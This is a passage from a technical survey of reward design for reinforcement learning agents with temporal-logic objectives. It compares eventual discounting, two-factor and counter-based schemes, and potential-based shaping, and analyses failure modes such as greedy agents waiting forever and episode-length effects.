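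Alur and colleagues also use this difference to prove that no reduction from safety formulas to discounted rewards can guarantee that every policy whose return is close enough to the best also has a satisfaction probability close to the best. This holds even if the designer may modify the environment, for instance by adding states, as long as each step of the new environment uses at most one step of the old. The result matters because learning algorithms usually stop at a nearly optimal policy.

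*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) describes the translation from LTL to discounted rewards as "impossible". That is true if the translation must work without the transition probabilities, but too strong if the environment is known and finite. In that case, the designer can work out where in the product process the agent can keep accepting forever, and give a single reward for getting there. Every formula then becomes a goal to reach once, for which a high enough γ exists. In the two-loop example, A would be worth 1 and B would be worth α, so the agent would choose A at any γ. A learner in an unknown environment cannot construct this reward, because it does not know which loops will last.

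Long-run averages avoid some of these limits. For F a, Alur and colleagues show that if the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step after arrival, the average equals the satisfaction probability, whatever the transition probabilities. For GF a, they prove that no finite reward machine that reads only the labels can work in every environment, because a run may satisfy the formula while visiting field a too rarely to affect the average much.

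*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that a machine that also reads the environment's states can do better. In the basic version of the construction, the designer must know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The machine gives a reward of 1 at every step while the agent keeps to a suitable accepting loop, including the steps between accepting visits. In the two-loop example, the average reward would be 1 for A and α for B. A more general version works without knowledge of which transitions are possible. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in the limit by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems, although it cannot guarantee a nearly optimal policy after any fixed amount of experience.

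Kazemi and colleagues tested average rewards on tasks that continue without resets and found them more effective than competing methods based on discounting. Their guarantee covers environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and which therefore have no dead ends like the one behind action B. An automaton can still add a dead end when it records an irreversible violation.

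## Eventual discounting: counting successes in place of steps

A run satisfies GF a if it has infinitely many accepting visits, however far apart, but ordinary discounting lowers the agent's return when there are more steps between them. The fix is to make the reward depend on the number of accepting visits, not their timing. Hahn's group did this first, without discounting, and two later groups turned the idea into a rule about discount factors.

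### A chance of stopping at every success

Hahn and colleagues add a target state to the product process. Each time the agent makes an accepting transition, it goes to the target with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as usual, where ζ is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's only reward is 1 for reaching the target, so the value of a policy is the probability that the agent ever gets there.

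A run with n accepting transitions reaches the target with probability 1 − ζⁿ. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1, no matter how many steps lie between them. In the two-loop example, the safe action A therefore scores 1 and the risky action B scores α.

Every satisfying run reaches the target, so the score is never below the satisfaction probability. It can be higher, because a failing run may reach the target before it fails. Hahn and colleagues prove that the excess is at most (1 − ζ) × f, where f is the average number of accepting transitions before the agent settles into a part of the product process that it never leaves. In a finite environment, every policy with the highest score is therefore probability-optimal once ζ is above some threshold. If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ works, since only such policies score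 1.

A low ζ can still mislead a learner in practice. Hahn and colleagues tested this on their model with two chains, where only the second chain leads to success. If the first chain has 20 accepting transitions, it scores 1 − 0.5²⁰ at ζ = 0.5, or about 0.999999, while the second scores 1. With ζ close to 0, Q-learning estimated equal values for the chains after 20,000 episodes, so the resulting policy chose between them at random and succeeded half the time. At higher values of ζ, the success rate jumped to 1.

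### One discount factor for successes, another for everything else

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) object in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning may not find the right values without discounting. If the robot can stand still without reward, the value of standing still equals the value of its current state, and many different numbers satisfy that equation. If the program starts with every value at 1, its updates will never lower them.

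Their own scheme discounts every step, at one of two rates. At an accepting state, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B, and the scheme discounts all later rewards by γ_B. At any other state, the agent receives no reward, and the discount factor is γ, which must be much closer to 1 than γ_B is. An agent that is in an accepting state at every step earns a discounted total of exactly 1, since (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1.

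For a loop that accepts every k steps, the value V just before an accepting visit satisfies V = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γᵏ⁻¹ V, so V = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γᵏ⁻¹). The table gives this value for γ_B = 0.99.

| γ | Accepts every 2 steps | Every 10 steps | Every 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.504 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two factors are equal in the first row, which gives ordinary discounting with smaller rewards. The second row uses the factors from Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments. With these factors, the agent rejects almost any gamble when the safe loop is short, but when the safe loop takes 1,000 steps, it prefers a gamble with a 51% chance of accepting at every step.

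To remove this remaining impatience, the designer has to move both factors towards 1, with γ approaching it fast enough that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0. Setting γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ), for example, meets this condition. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that each policy's value then approaches its satisfaction probability, and that above some threshold for γ the best policy is probability-optimal. As with ordinary discounting of a goal reached once, the threshold depends on the environment.

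They tested the scheme on a small grid where the robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slipped sideways. It had to reach a safe cell, stay there and never enter an unsafe one. The shortest route carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a longer route that was certain to succeed.

### Discounting only at accepting states

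Voloshin and colleagues set the factor outside accepting states to exactly 1, as in the last row of the table, and call the result eventual discounting. Let bᵢ be the automaton's state at step i. The value of a policy is the average of

Γ₀r₀ + Γ₁r₁ + Γ₂r₂ + …

where rᵢ is 1 if bᵢ is accepting and 0 otherwise. The weight Γ₀ is 1, and each later weight Γᵢ is γ multiplied by itself once for every accepting visit before step i. If the automaton accepts at steps 1, 4 and 5, for example, the weights at those steps are 1, γ and γ², and the gap between the first two visits makes no difference.

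Under this convention, a visit does not discount its own reward. Some versions include the current visit in the discount, so the reward for the first visit is γ instead of 1. This multiplies every value by γ and does not change the ranking of policies. The calculations below use the first convention.

A run with n accepting visits earns

1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

The published proof has one term too many in the sum, but its closed form is correct. As n grows, γⁿ approaches 0, so a run that satisfies the formula earns 1/(1 − γ) regardless of timing, which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

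In the two-loop example, A is now worth 1/(1 − γ) and B is worth α/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, the values are 100 and 60, whereas ordinary discounting gave 50.3 and 60. The agent chooses A for every α below 1 and every γ strictly between 0 and 1. At the fork, the shortcut is worth 90, and the road and the detour are both worth 100. The road and the detour tie because, as Jackermeier and Abate point out, the number of steps to field a no longer affects the return.

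Multiplying these values by 1 − γ turns them into scores between 0 and 1. A satisfying run scores 1, and a failing run with n accepting visits scores 1 − γⁿ. These scores equal the probabilities of reaching Hahn's target when ζ = γ, so the two schemes rank all policies the same way. But eventual discounting rewards every accepting visit, while Hahn's agent, with ζ = 0.99, makes 100 accepting transitions on average before it receives its single reward.

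Eventual discounting has one fewer parameter than the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues and needs no condition linking two discount factors, but it brings back the undiscounted steps they warned about. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest value is a good one, but their proof doesn't establish whether Q-learning will find it.

### How much probability the agent can lose

Let P be a policy's satisfaction probability, and let O be the average number of accepting visits on its failing runs. Satisfying runs score 1, so the policy's score is

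P + (1 − P) × (the average of 1 − γⁿ over failing runs).

The second term is never negative, so the score is at least P. To limit it from above, write γⁿ as e⁻ˣ with x = n × log(1/γ), using the natural logarithm. Since e⁻ˣ is never less than 1 − x, a failing run scores at most n × log(1/γ), and the average over failing runs is at most O × log(1/γ). This gives the lemma of Voloshin and colleagues:

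P ≤ score ≤ P + O × log(1/γ).

Their theorem compares the agent's policy, which has the highest score, with the policy that has the highest satisfaction probability. Let M be the largest value of O for any available policy. Each of the two scores is within M × log(1/γ) of the true probability. Since the agent's policy has at least as high a score as the other, its satisfaction probability can be lower by at most the sum of the two errors:

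loss ≤ 2 × log(1/γ) × M.

If no single policy attains the highest probability, the proof uses a sequence of policies that approaches it. Suppose failing runs contain at most 10 accepting visits on average. At γ = 0.99, log(1/γ) is about 0.01005, so the agent loses at most about 0.20 of satisfaction probability. At γ = 0.999, it loses at most about 0.02.

The factor of 2 is unnecessary because a policy's score is never below its satisfaction probability. The best policy's satisfaction probability is therefore at most its own score, which is at most the score of the agent's policy. The loss is then at most the error in the agent's score, which is at most log(1/γ) × M, or about 0.10 and 0.01 in the two cases. Hahn and colleagues had already used this one-sided argument to prove their threshold for ζ.

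The important factor is therefore how often a run can visit accepting states and still fail. The automata in the background section show that this depends heavily on the formula.

| Formula | Accepting visits on a failing run |
|---|---|
| F a | None |
| GF a | One for each step in field a, until the robot stops returning |
| FG a | One for each step in field a after the jump, until the robot leaves |
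| G ¬b | One for each step before the robot enters field b |

For F a, M is 0 and the agent loses nothing at any γ, whatever the transition probabilities. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Alur and colleagues, which concerns rewards with the same discount at every step. For G ¬b, eventual discounting is the same as ordinary discounting, because the automaton accepts at every step until the violation. An agent may then prefer a policy that is certain to fail after a long time to one that has a fair chance of never failing.

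### Policies that succeed many times before they fail

The robot that can keep to the slope or try the ditch shows what can go wrong with FG a. On the slope, it slides out with probability 0.01 at each step, so if it jumps to the accepting state there, it makes 100 accepting visits on average before it fails. Trying the ditch instead scores 0.9.

The slope scores (1 − γ)/(1 − 0.99γ), because each further visit requires the robot to stay in the field for another step. At γ = 0.9 this is about 0.917, so the agent stays on the slope and its satisfaction probability is 0. At γ = 0.99 the slope scores only 0.503, and the agent correctly tries the ditch. The theorem does not guarantee that choice, since with M = 100 its bound is about 2 and the loss in satisfaction probability cannot exceed 1.

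With infinitely many policies, there may be no γ that is high enough. Suppose the robot can brace itself to reduce the risk of sliding to any level above zero. With a risk of 0.0001 per step, the slope scores 0.990 at γ = 0.99, well above the ditch. Raising γ doesn't solve the problem, because for every γ below 1 there is a risk small enough that the slope again scores more than 0.9. All these policies are certain to fail, but each policy's average number of accepting visits grows without limit as its risk shrinks, so M is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

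Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe such policies as "indistinguishable from actual probability-optimal policies until the heat death of the universe". They suspect that no method can avoid it without strong assumptions about the environment. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' impossibility result for learning from finite experience.

If the environment has finitely many states and actions, M is finite, because only finitely many policies matter. The loss then shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Voloshin and colleagues point out that computers have finite precision, so in practice the number of policies is always finite, but this is little reassurance when M is large. If M is a million, the designer has to set γ within about 5 × 10⁻⁹ of 1 to bring the theorem's bound down to 1%.

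### Learning from imagined progress

Eventual discounting determines which policy is best, but the agent still has to find it, and rewards are rare when an accepting visit requires several subtasks. Voloshin and colleagues address this with counterfactual experience replay. Ordinary experience replay stores past steps so that the agent can learn from them repeatedly. Their version also stores what would have happened if the automaton had been in a different state.

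This is possible because the program knows the automaton completely, and because the automaton's state has no effect on how the environment moves. Suppose the robot walks from field c into field a under the formula FG a. From this single step the program can store four records:

| Imagined automaton state | Move | Next automaton state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot's step | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | The robot's step | 1 | 1 |
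| 2 | The robot's step | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | A jump before the step | 1 | 1 |

From the second record, the agent learns that entering field a is good after a jump, even if it has never jumped. Likewise, if the task is to alternate between two zones, a robot that reaches the second zone can learn from this as if it had already visited the first.

Q-learning can use such records one at a time. Policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, need whole runs because they add up all the later rewards. For these methods, the program recomputes each recorded run from every possible starting state of the automaton and adds copies with a jump inserted wherever the automaton allows one.

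Voloshin and colleagues ran seven experiments in four domains, each with 10 random seeds. For continuous actions they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method.

| Domain | Task | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, a 10 × 10 grid | Alternate between two areas forever and avoid a third | Q-learning, γ = 0.99 |
| Pacman, a 5 × 8 grid | Reach the food and never meet the ghost | Q-learning, γ = 0.999 |
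| Flatworld, a continuous plane | Reach a zone and stay, or alternate between two zones and avoid a third | Q-learning with γ = 0.95, and PPO |
| Carlo, a driving simulator | Circle a track forever without crashing | PPO |

The baseline was the same learner without the imagined records. The records clearly sped up learning everywhere except in Carlo, where they made less difference.

These results support the replay method but provide little evidence about eventual discounting, since they don't include a comparison with an agent trained on ordinary discounted rewards. Only Pacman involved chance, through a ghost that chased the agent with probability 0.8 and otherwise moved at random. The other domains are deterministic, so if the task is possible, some policy completes it with certainty. The agent never had to choose between a safe, slow loop and a fast, risky one.

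The experiments also did not establish how often the final policies satisfy their formulas. Voloshin and colleagues call this a "challenging open problem" except where states and actions are finite, and they judged success by whether the agents' behaviour looked right. The training runs in Carlo lasted 500 steps, so they cannot rule out a policy that circles the track many times and then crashes. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for such a policy either.

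### Rewards that grow with the number of successes

In *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023) make early successes count for less. They add a counter to the product process that counts accepting visits up to a limit K, and the reward rises with the count. An accepting visit with reward r applies a discount factor of 1 − r to everything later. Other steps have a fixed discount factor γ slightly below 1, as in the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, which is the special case K = 0.

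Discounting by 1 − r after a visit with reward r keeps the values comparable. If the rest of a run is worth 1, adding such a visit at the front gives r + (1 − r) × 1 = 1. A run that accepts at every step is therefore worth 1 even if the designer varies the reward from visit to visit.

Shao and Kwiatkowska illustrate the benefit with a two-route grid in which the agent must reach cells labelled a and stay in such cells forever. The upper route passes through nine of these cells before a dead end. The lower route has none until its end, where the agent can stay in one forever, but first it must pass a gate that lets it through with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends it to a forbidden cell. With a constant reward of 0.1, the nine visits are worth 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 0.61. If the rewards instead rise from 0 to 0.08 over the nine visits, they are worth only about 0.31, so the agent is less likely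 to mistake the dead end for success.

The designer has to choose γ and the largest reward, U. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, argues that earlier schemes leave it unclear how to set such parameters even for someone who knows a good deal about the environment. The 2023 paper recommends

U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C × N + D),

where C is the average number of accepting visits before a failing run settles into permanent failure, D is the average number of unrewarded steps before a successful run settles into permanent success, and N is the average number of steps between accepting visits after that. For the grid with the gate, C and D are about 10 and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95.

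According to the full proof, this rule usually suffices if the best policy's satisfaction probability exceeds the next best by about 0.5. Without such a gap it can fail, because a policy that never satisfies the formula can earn 0.65 from just ten visits with a reward of 0.1.

When C is unknown, Shao and Kwiatkowska propose using the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability as an upper bound. This is too low for some environments. Suppose a robot leaves an accepting state for a dead end only after winning ten fair coin tosses in a row, and returns to the accepting state after each loss. This takes eleven states, so the proposed bound is 22, but the robot visits the accepting state 1,024 times on average.

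Shao and Kwiatkowska's evaluation is more informative than that of Voloshin and colleagues. Every 10,000 training steps, they measured the current policy's satisfaction probability with the model checker PRISM, which was feasible because all the test environments were finite. They ran each experiment 100 times and compared their method with those of three other groups, led by Hahn, Bozkurt and Hasanbeig. They also tested "counterfactual imagining", which, like counterfactual experience replay, updates the values for every possible automaton state after each step.

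The counter and the imagined updates together gave the fastest and most stable learning on the grid with the gate. The methods from Hahn's and Bozkurt's groups converged more slowly, and the method from Hasanbeig's group did not converge. The second test used an icy 8 × 8 grid with holes, where the agent moved in the intended direction only a third of the time. The agent had to keep returning to one of two camps without ever falling into a hole. Learners with imagined updates found the best policy after about 150,000 steps, while the three older methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million.

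Most of that improvement seems to come from the imagined updates, because learners that used them without the counter also converged at around 150,000 steps. The counter helped more in a larger office environment with longer tasks. There, learning took 96.8 seconds with the counter alone, 70.2 with imagined updates alone and 27.5 with both. The combination did need about 38% more computing time per step than the counter alone.

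Shao and Kwiatkowska also varied the parameters on the grid with the gate. The agent failed to learn the best policy when U was 0.5 or γ was 0.9. With U = 0.5, the nine visits on the upper route are worth up to 0.88, more than the lower route's maximum of 0.8. With γ = 0.9, ten unrewarded steps reduce the value of the lower route by about 65%. More cautious settings, with U = 0.01 or γ = 0.995, did no harm, so a designer who is unsure can choose a smaller reward and a higher discount factor than the rule gives.

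## Why the repaired agent has no reason to hurry

Under eventual discounting, a delay before an accepting visit does not reduce the agent's return. The agent therefore has no reason to gamble on a faster route, but it also does not prefer a quick success to a slow one. In some situations it does not even prefer succeeding to putting success off forever.

### Equal values for fast and slow

With γ = 0.99, the road and the detour at the fork are both worth 100 because, as Jackermeier and Abate observe, the number of steps no longer counts. The two routes would still tie if the detour took ten million steps, and a robot that tossed a coin to choose between them would do equally well. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) use eventual discounting for their own method in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* and also note that it ignores elapsed time.

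The robot still has to take one of the routes, so details unrelated to the task determine which one. Many programs pick the first of several equally good actions in a list, so the robot takes the detour if the programmer listed it before the road.

There are also ties along each route. Suppose the robot on the road can step back as well as forward. Every point is worth 100, because the robot can still be certain of reaching the field from there. Bagatella and colleagues describe a "potentially flat value landscape", and on the road it is completely flat, so the robot cannot tell which way to walk even from perfectly learned values. A robot that breaks the ties with a fair coin, and always steps forward from the start of the road, takes 100 steps on average to cover a distance of 10 steps. On the detour it takes 10,000 on average. Because it is certain to arrive in both cases, this wandering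 has the same value under eventual discounting as walking straight to the field.

### From slow to never

Now suppose the robot has only two actions at the fork. "Go" takes it to field a with certainty, and "wait" leaves it where it is. We again multiply all values by 1 − γ, so that certain success is worth 1.

Learning programs usually use the value of an action, which is the average result of taking that action once and then acting as well as possible. The true value of going is 1. The true value of waiting is also 1, because after one wait the robot is back at the fork and can still go. A greedy policy, which always takes an action with the highest value, may therefore choose either. If it chooses to wait, it faces the same choice at the next step and waits again.

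| Policy at the fork | Value |
|---|---|
| Go at once | 1 |
| Wait 1,000 steps, then go | 1 |
| Go with probability 0.0001 at each step | 1 |
| Always wait | 0 |

The last policy is greedy with respect to the correct values, but it receives no reward. Under ordinary discounting with γ = 0.99, waiting once would lower the value from 1 to 0.99, so going would be strictly better and the greedy policy would choose it.

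A robot with the task GF a faces this choice again after every visit. It may visit the field a hundred times and then wait forever. With FG a, the agent can also delay the jump to the accepting part of the automaton. A robot on the level, safe part of field a loses nothing by jumping later, but if it never jumps, its return is 0. This delay is less serious than the one under GF a, because a robot that stays in the field satisfies FG a whether or not it jumps.

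### Correct values do not guarantee a good policy

Maximising the probability of reaching field a is the same as maximising an undiscounted reward of 1 on arrival. Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes classifies problems of this kind, with no discounting and no negative rewards, as positive models. In these models, a policy can act greedily on the optimal values and still not be optimal.

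Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, give the missing condition for an agent that must reach a target before it enters a forbidden region. They use two terms and methods derived from Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage's theory of gambling:

- A policy is thrifty if no action it takes lowers the optimal value on average. Going and waiting both pass this test.
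- A policy is equalizing if the value still outstanding shrinks to zero. To measure this, take the optimal value of the agent's state after n steps, count it as 0 in runs that have already ended, and average over all runs.

By their theorem, a policy is optimal exactly when it is both thrifty and equalizing. For the robot that always waits, the outstanding value is 1 after any number of steps, so the policy is thrifty but not equalizing. On the detour, the outstanding value is 1 until the robot arrives and 0 afterwards. On the endless lane, where the fair-coin robot's average wait is infinite, the outstanding value is about 0.08 after 100 steps and 0.008 after 10,000. It tends to zero, so even that walk is optimal. The equalizing condition rules out only waiting forever, so it does not favour speed.

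Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that an optimal greedy policy exists if every policy eventually reaches the target or the forbidden region. This assumption excludes the robot that always waits.

In a finite environment, at least one greedy policy is always optimal, so the only difficulty is how the agent breaks ties. With infinitely many states, a greedy agent can fail even without ties. *Greatest Fixed Points of Probabilistic Min/Max Polynomial Equations* (2015) gives an example with objects that can multiply. The controller can use up an object for a 1/3 chance of producing the target, or try to split it, which leaves two copies with probability 2/3 and nothing otherwise. Splitting the first object once and then using up both copies raises the chance of success from 1/3 to 2/3 × (1 − (2/3)²) = 10/27, or about 0.37. Each further round of splitting raises it again, toward an optimal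 value of 1/2 that no policy attains. Under that optimal value, splitting an object is worth 2/3 × (1 − (1/2)²) = 1/2 and using it up is worth only 1/3, so a greedy controller splits at every opportunity and never produces the target.

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a related failure in *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013), and Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares later discussed it in their work on agents that reason about their own successors. An agent has to press a button eventually, but can do so at any time. It may leave the button alone today if it can prove that its later self will make sure the button gets pressed. The later self follows the same rule, and the agent trusts its later self's proofs as much as its own, so it concludes that the button will be pressed and does nothing. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button. The greedy robot also leaves the job to its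 later self at every step, but for a different reason. The agent in the paradox accepts a false statement about what it will do because it trusts its own proofs too much. The robot's values are correct, since it really could wait and then succeed with certainty. The mistake is in the greedy rule, which treats what the robot could do later as what it will do.

### When the values themselves are wrong

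A separate fault is that the learner may settle on incorrect values if some steps are undiscounted. Bozkurt's group had warned of this, and Xuan and colleagues analyse it in detail. Learning programs look for values that satisfy the Bellman equation. For a fixed policy, this equation sets the value of each state equal to the reward there plus the discounted average value of the next state. If the discount factor outside accepting states is 1, the equation can have many solutions.

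Their example has three states. From the start, action α leads to an accepting state and action β leads to a dead end, and the agent remains in either one forever. With the scaled rewards of Bozkurt's group, the equations for the two final states are

V(accepting) = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B × V(accepting)

V(dead end) = V(dead end).

The first equation has the single solution 1, but every number solves the second. If the learner learns a value of 2 for the dead end, β looks twice as good as α, and the agent walks into the dead end.

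The true value of a dead end is 0, the smallest non-negative solution. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) gives the general version for goals that only need to be reached once. Among all solutions between 0 and 1, the true probabilities of reaching the goal are the lowest in every state.

Xuan and colleagues remove the ambiguity with a condition on the states where a run can end up. Under a fixed policy in a finite environment, every run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and in which it can get from any state to any other. The condition is that every state in such a group must have value 0 if the group contains no accepting state. They prove that the true value function is the only solution when the discount factor outside accepting states is below 1, and the only solution that meets this condition when that factor equals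 1.

1. If every step has a discount factor below 1, two solutions cannot differ. Each application of the equation would shrink the largest difference between them, yet it must also leave both solutions unchanged.
2. Suppose that the factor outside accepting states is 1, but that every final group contains an accepting state. The agent is then certain to keep reaching accepting states. The proof treats the whole stretch from one accepting visit to the next as a single step, with discount factor γ_B. Since γ_B is below 1, the values of accepting states have only one solution, and they determine all the others. Every value turns out to be 1.
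3. If some final groups have no accepting state, the condition fixes their values at 0. The remaining states are ones that the agent eventually leaves for good. Their values depend only on the discounts and rewards along the way and on where the run ends up, so they too have a single solution.

This condition does not solve the greedy robot's problem at the fork. It applies to one policy at a time, and for "always wait" it correctly requires a value of 0. But a Q-learner estimates the value of the best policy, and its equation for the fork is V = max(1, V), which holds for any V of at least 1. Even if the learner finds the correct solution, V = 1, going and waiting still have the same value.

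Setting dead ends to 0 also requires knowing which states are dead ends. A program that stores a separate value for each state can start every value at 0, and the dead ends stay at 0 because they never lead to a reward. In a neural network the states share parameters, so an update for one state can move a dead end's value away from 0, and there is no discount to shrink it back.

### Why training often hides the waiting

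A Q-learner that starts with all its values at 0 usually does go, because its estimate for waiting approaches the true value from below and lags behind its estimate for going. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, so that each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. The target for going is 1. The target for waiting is the larger of the two current estimates, since the robot is back at the fork. If the robot tries each action once per round, going first, the estimates are:

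| Round | Go | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.688 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.813 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.891 |

The robot behaves well because its estimate for waiting is still too low. Each update moves that estimate halfway towards the estimate for going, but never past it. After ten rounds the gap is about 0.005, and after roughly sixty it is too small for double-precision numbers to record. In practice the gap lasts longer, because a learner that mostly takes the better-looking action rarely tries waiting.

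Noise can reverse the order of the two estimates. Suppose that going now means taking the shortcut, which succeeds with probability 0.9, so that both actions are truly worth 0.9. If the first four attempts succeed, the estimates are those in the table, 0.938 for going and 0.813 for waiting. If the fifth attempt fails, the estimate for going drops to 0.469. Waiting then has the higher estimate, and its target is that same estimate, so further waiting changes nothing. The robot can recover only by trying random actions, as most learners do during training. Two successful attempts would raise the estimate for going to 0.867, above the 0.813 for waiting. If the robot acts at random a tenth of the time and chooses evenly between the two actions, it makes two attempts in about 40 steps on average. If training stopped right after the failure and the robot then acted greedily, it would wait forever.

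The estimate for waiting can rise but never fall, because its target is never lower than the estimate. A few lucky successes can therefore push it above 0.9 permanently. A smaller learning rate makes large swings less likely, but it does not lower an overestimate.

High initial values, a common way to make a learner try unfamiliar actions, cause the same problem without any noise. Brázdil and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, study learners that keep an upper and a lower bound on each value and always take the action with the highest upper bound. In their example, an agent can move back and forth between two states whose true value is 0.5, and all upper bounds start at 1. Because the other state's upper bound is 1, the upper bound for moving there stays at 1, and the agent keeps circling. The upper bound stays 0.5 too high however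 long the program runs.

The repair merges each set of states in which the agent can circle forever into one state that keeps only the actions leading out. A set that contains a target gets the value 1, and any other set with no way out gets the value 0. Merging does not change the optimal values. At the fork it would delete the action "wait", and in the example with three states it would give the dead end its correct value. It would not help the robot choose between the road and the detour, because both lead out of the fork and are certain to succeed.

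A learner that does not know the environment has to infer these sets from experience. Brázdil and colleagues prove that if a simulated run goes on long enough without ending, the states and actions that recur most often very probably form such a set. The calculation requires upper limits on the numbers of states and actions and a lower limit on the transition probabilities. A later version, *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), corrects a claim in the original, because the algorithm as first presented might never follow a nearly optimal policy.

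Methods that evaluate the agent's actual behaviour are less prone than Q-learning to waiting forever. Policy iteration computes the value of the current policy before improving it, so it would assign 0 to "always wait" and switch to going. It would then stick with going if it changes an action only for a strictly better one. If it broke ties in favour of waiting, it would alternate between the two forever. Policy gradient methods learn from the rewards of whole runs, which are zero when the agent only waits.

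### Episode length as a hidden deadline

Training runs also have to stop. Programs usually cut each run, called an episode, after a fixed number of steps T, and this acts as a deadline that appears nowhere in the formula. Suppose a learner adds up the eventually discounted rewards within each episode and ignores whatever would have come later. In the three-route example, the robot receives a reward for every step that remains after it reaches field a. With γ = 0.99, the routes are worth:

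| Episode length | Road | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 33.1 | 34.4 | 0 |
| 200 steps | 85.2 | 77.7 | 63.4 |
| 1,000 steps | 99.995 | 89.996 | 99.988 |
| No limit | 100 | 90 | 100 |

With episodes of 200 steps, the robot learns to take the road, which is presumably what the designer wants. With 50 steps it takes the shortcut, so the impatience that eventual discounting was meant to remove returns. With 1,000 steps it should still prefer the road to the detour, but only by 0.007, a difference that random variation between runs can easily hide. A designer who lengthens the episodes to make training more faithful to the formula also weakens the preference for speed.

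Ordinary discounting can be interpreted similarly. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the discounted reward for reaching a target equals the probability of reaching it before a random deadline, which arrives at each step with probability 1 − γ. For example, the road's value of 0.904 at γ = 0.99 is the robot's chance of reaching its target before the deadline. Eventual discounting removes this random deadline from all steps outside accepting states, and the episode limit replaces it with a fixed one.

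A deadline causes no conflict if the fastest action is also the safest. In an example from *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019), an agent has three actions that reach the target with probability 7/8, 1/2 or 0 at each attempt, and otherwise it stays where it is. Either of the first two, if repeated, is certain to succeed eventually, so they tie when there is no deadline. Under any finite deadline, the first is more likely to succeed. Within three steps, for example, it succeeds with probability 99.8% and the second with 87.5%. But at the fork, the shortcut is faster and less reliable than the road, so the choice of T matters.

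For a Q-learner, the effect depends on how the program handles the last step. If it treats the cut as a true ending, the final wait has a target of 0. A robot that waits through whole episodes then receives one such update every T steps, which is roughly like discounting waiting by a factor of 1 − 1/T. If the program treats the cut as an interruption and fills in the estimated value of the current state, waiting carries no penalty and the tie remains. Two programs with the same formula, rewards and episode length can therefore produce different behaviour at the fork.

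The cut also means that a designer watching the robot can't tell whether it will go after 2T steps or never go. Voloshin and colleagues suggest a reasonable relaxation, which is to require the system to behave in a certain way for a long but finite time. This would make the deadline explicit.

No published experiment appears to have measured how often agents trained with eventual discounting delay or wait forever, so the case against the scheme rests on calculations like those above. Voloshin's group did not test for waiting, and Shao and Kwiatkowska discounted the steps between accepting visits, which breaks the tie between acting now and acting later. A simple, direct test would be to give a Q-learner a fork with a "wait" action, vary the initial values, the noise and the episode length, and record how long the greedy policy takes to leave.

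## Shaped rewards: a sense of progress without a preference for speed

An agent that earns reward only at accepting visits learns nothing about its task until it makes one. The farming robot that has to visit field a and then field c, over and over, can reach field a many times without any sign that this was useful. Eventual discounting makes this harder, since even the correct values can be the same across states. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* still gives sparse rewards as the reason learning from formal specifications is hard.

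Reward shaping gives the agent extra reward for progress, which can make learning much faster. But the standard kind adds the same total to every successful run, so it can't make the agent prefer a quick success to a slow one.

### Potentials and distance to acceptance

A careless bonus can ruin a task. If a robot earns 1 point whenever it steps closer to field a, it can step back and forth forever and collect points without arriving. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave the standard remedy in 1999. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

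γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A step back now takes away roughly the reward that the step forward added. Under ordinary discounting, the extra rewards over T steps add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the potentials in between cancel. As T grows, the first term tends to 0 if the potentials are bounded. Every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies does not change.

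Camacho, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, suggest deriving potentials from the automaton, so that the potential rises as the number of automaton steps to acceptance falls. In their example, a care robot earns 100 if its patient takes medication after eating lunch. The potential is 0 at the start, 50 after lunch and 100 after the medication. It depends only on progress through the formula, so a robot ten steps from the kitchen has the same potential as one a thousand steps away.

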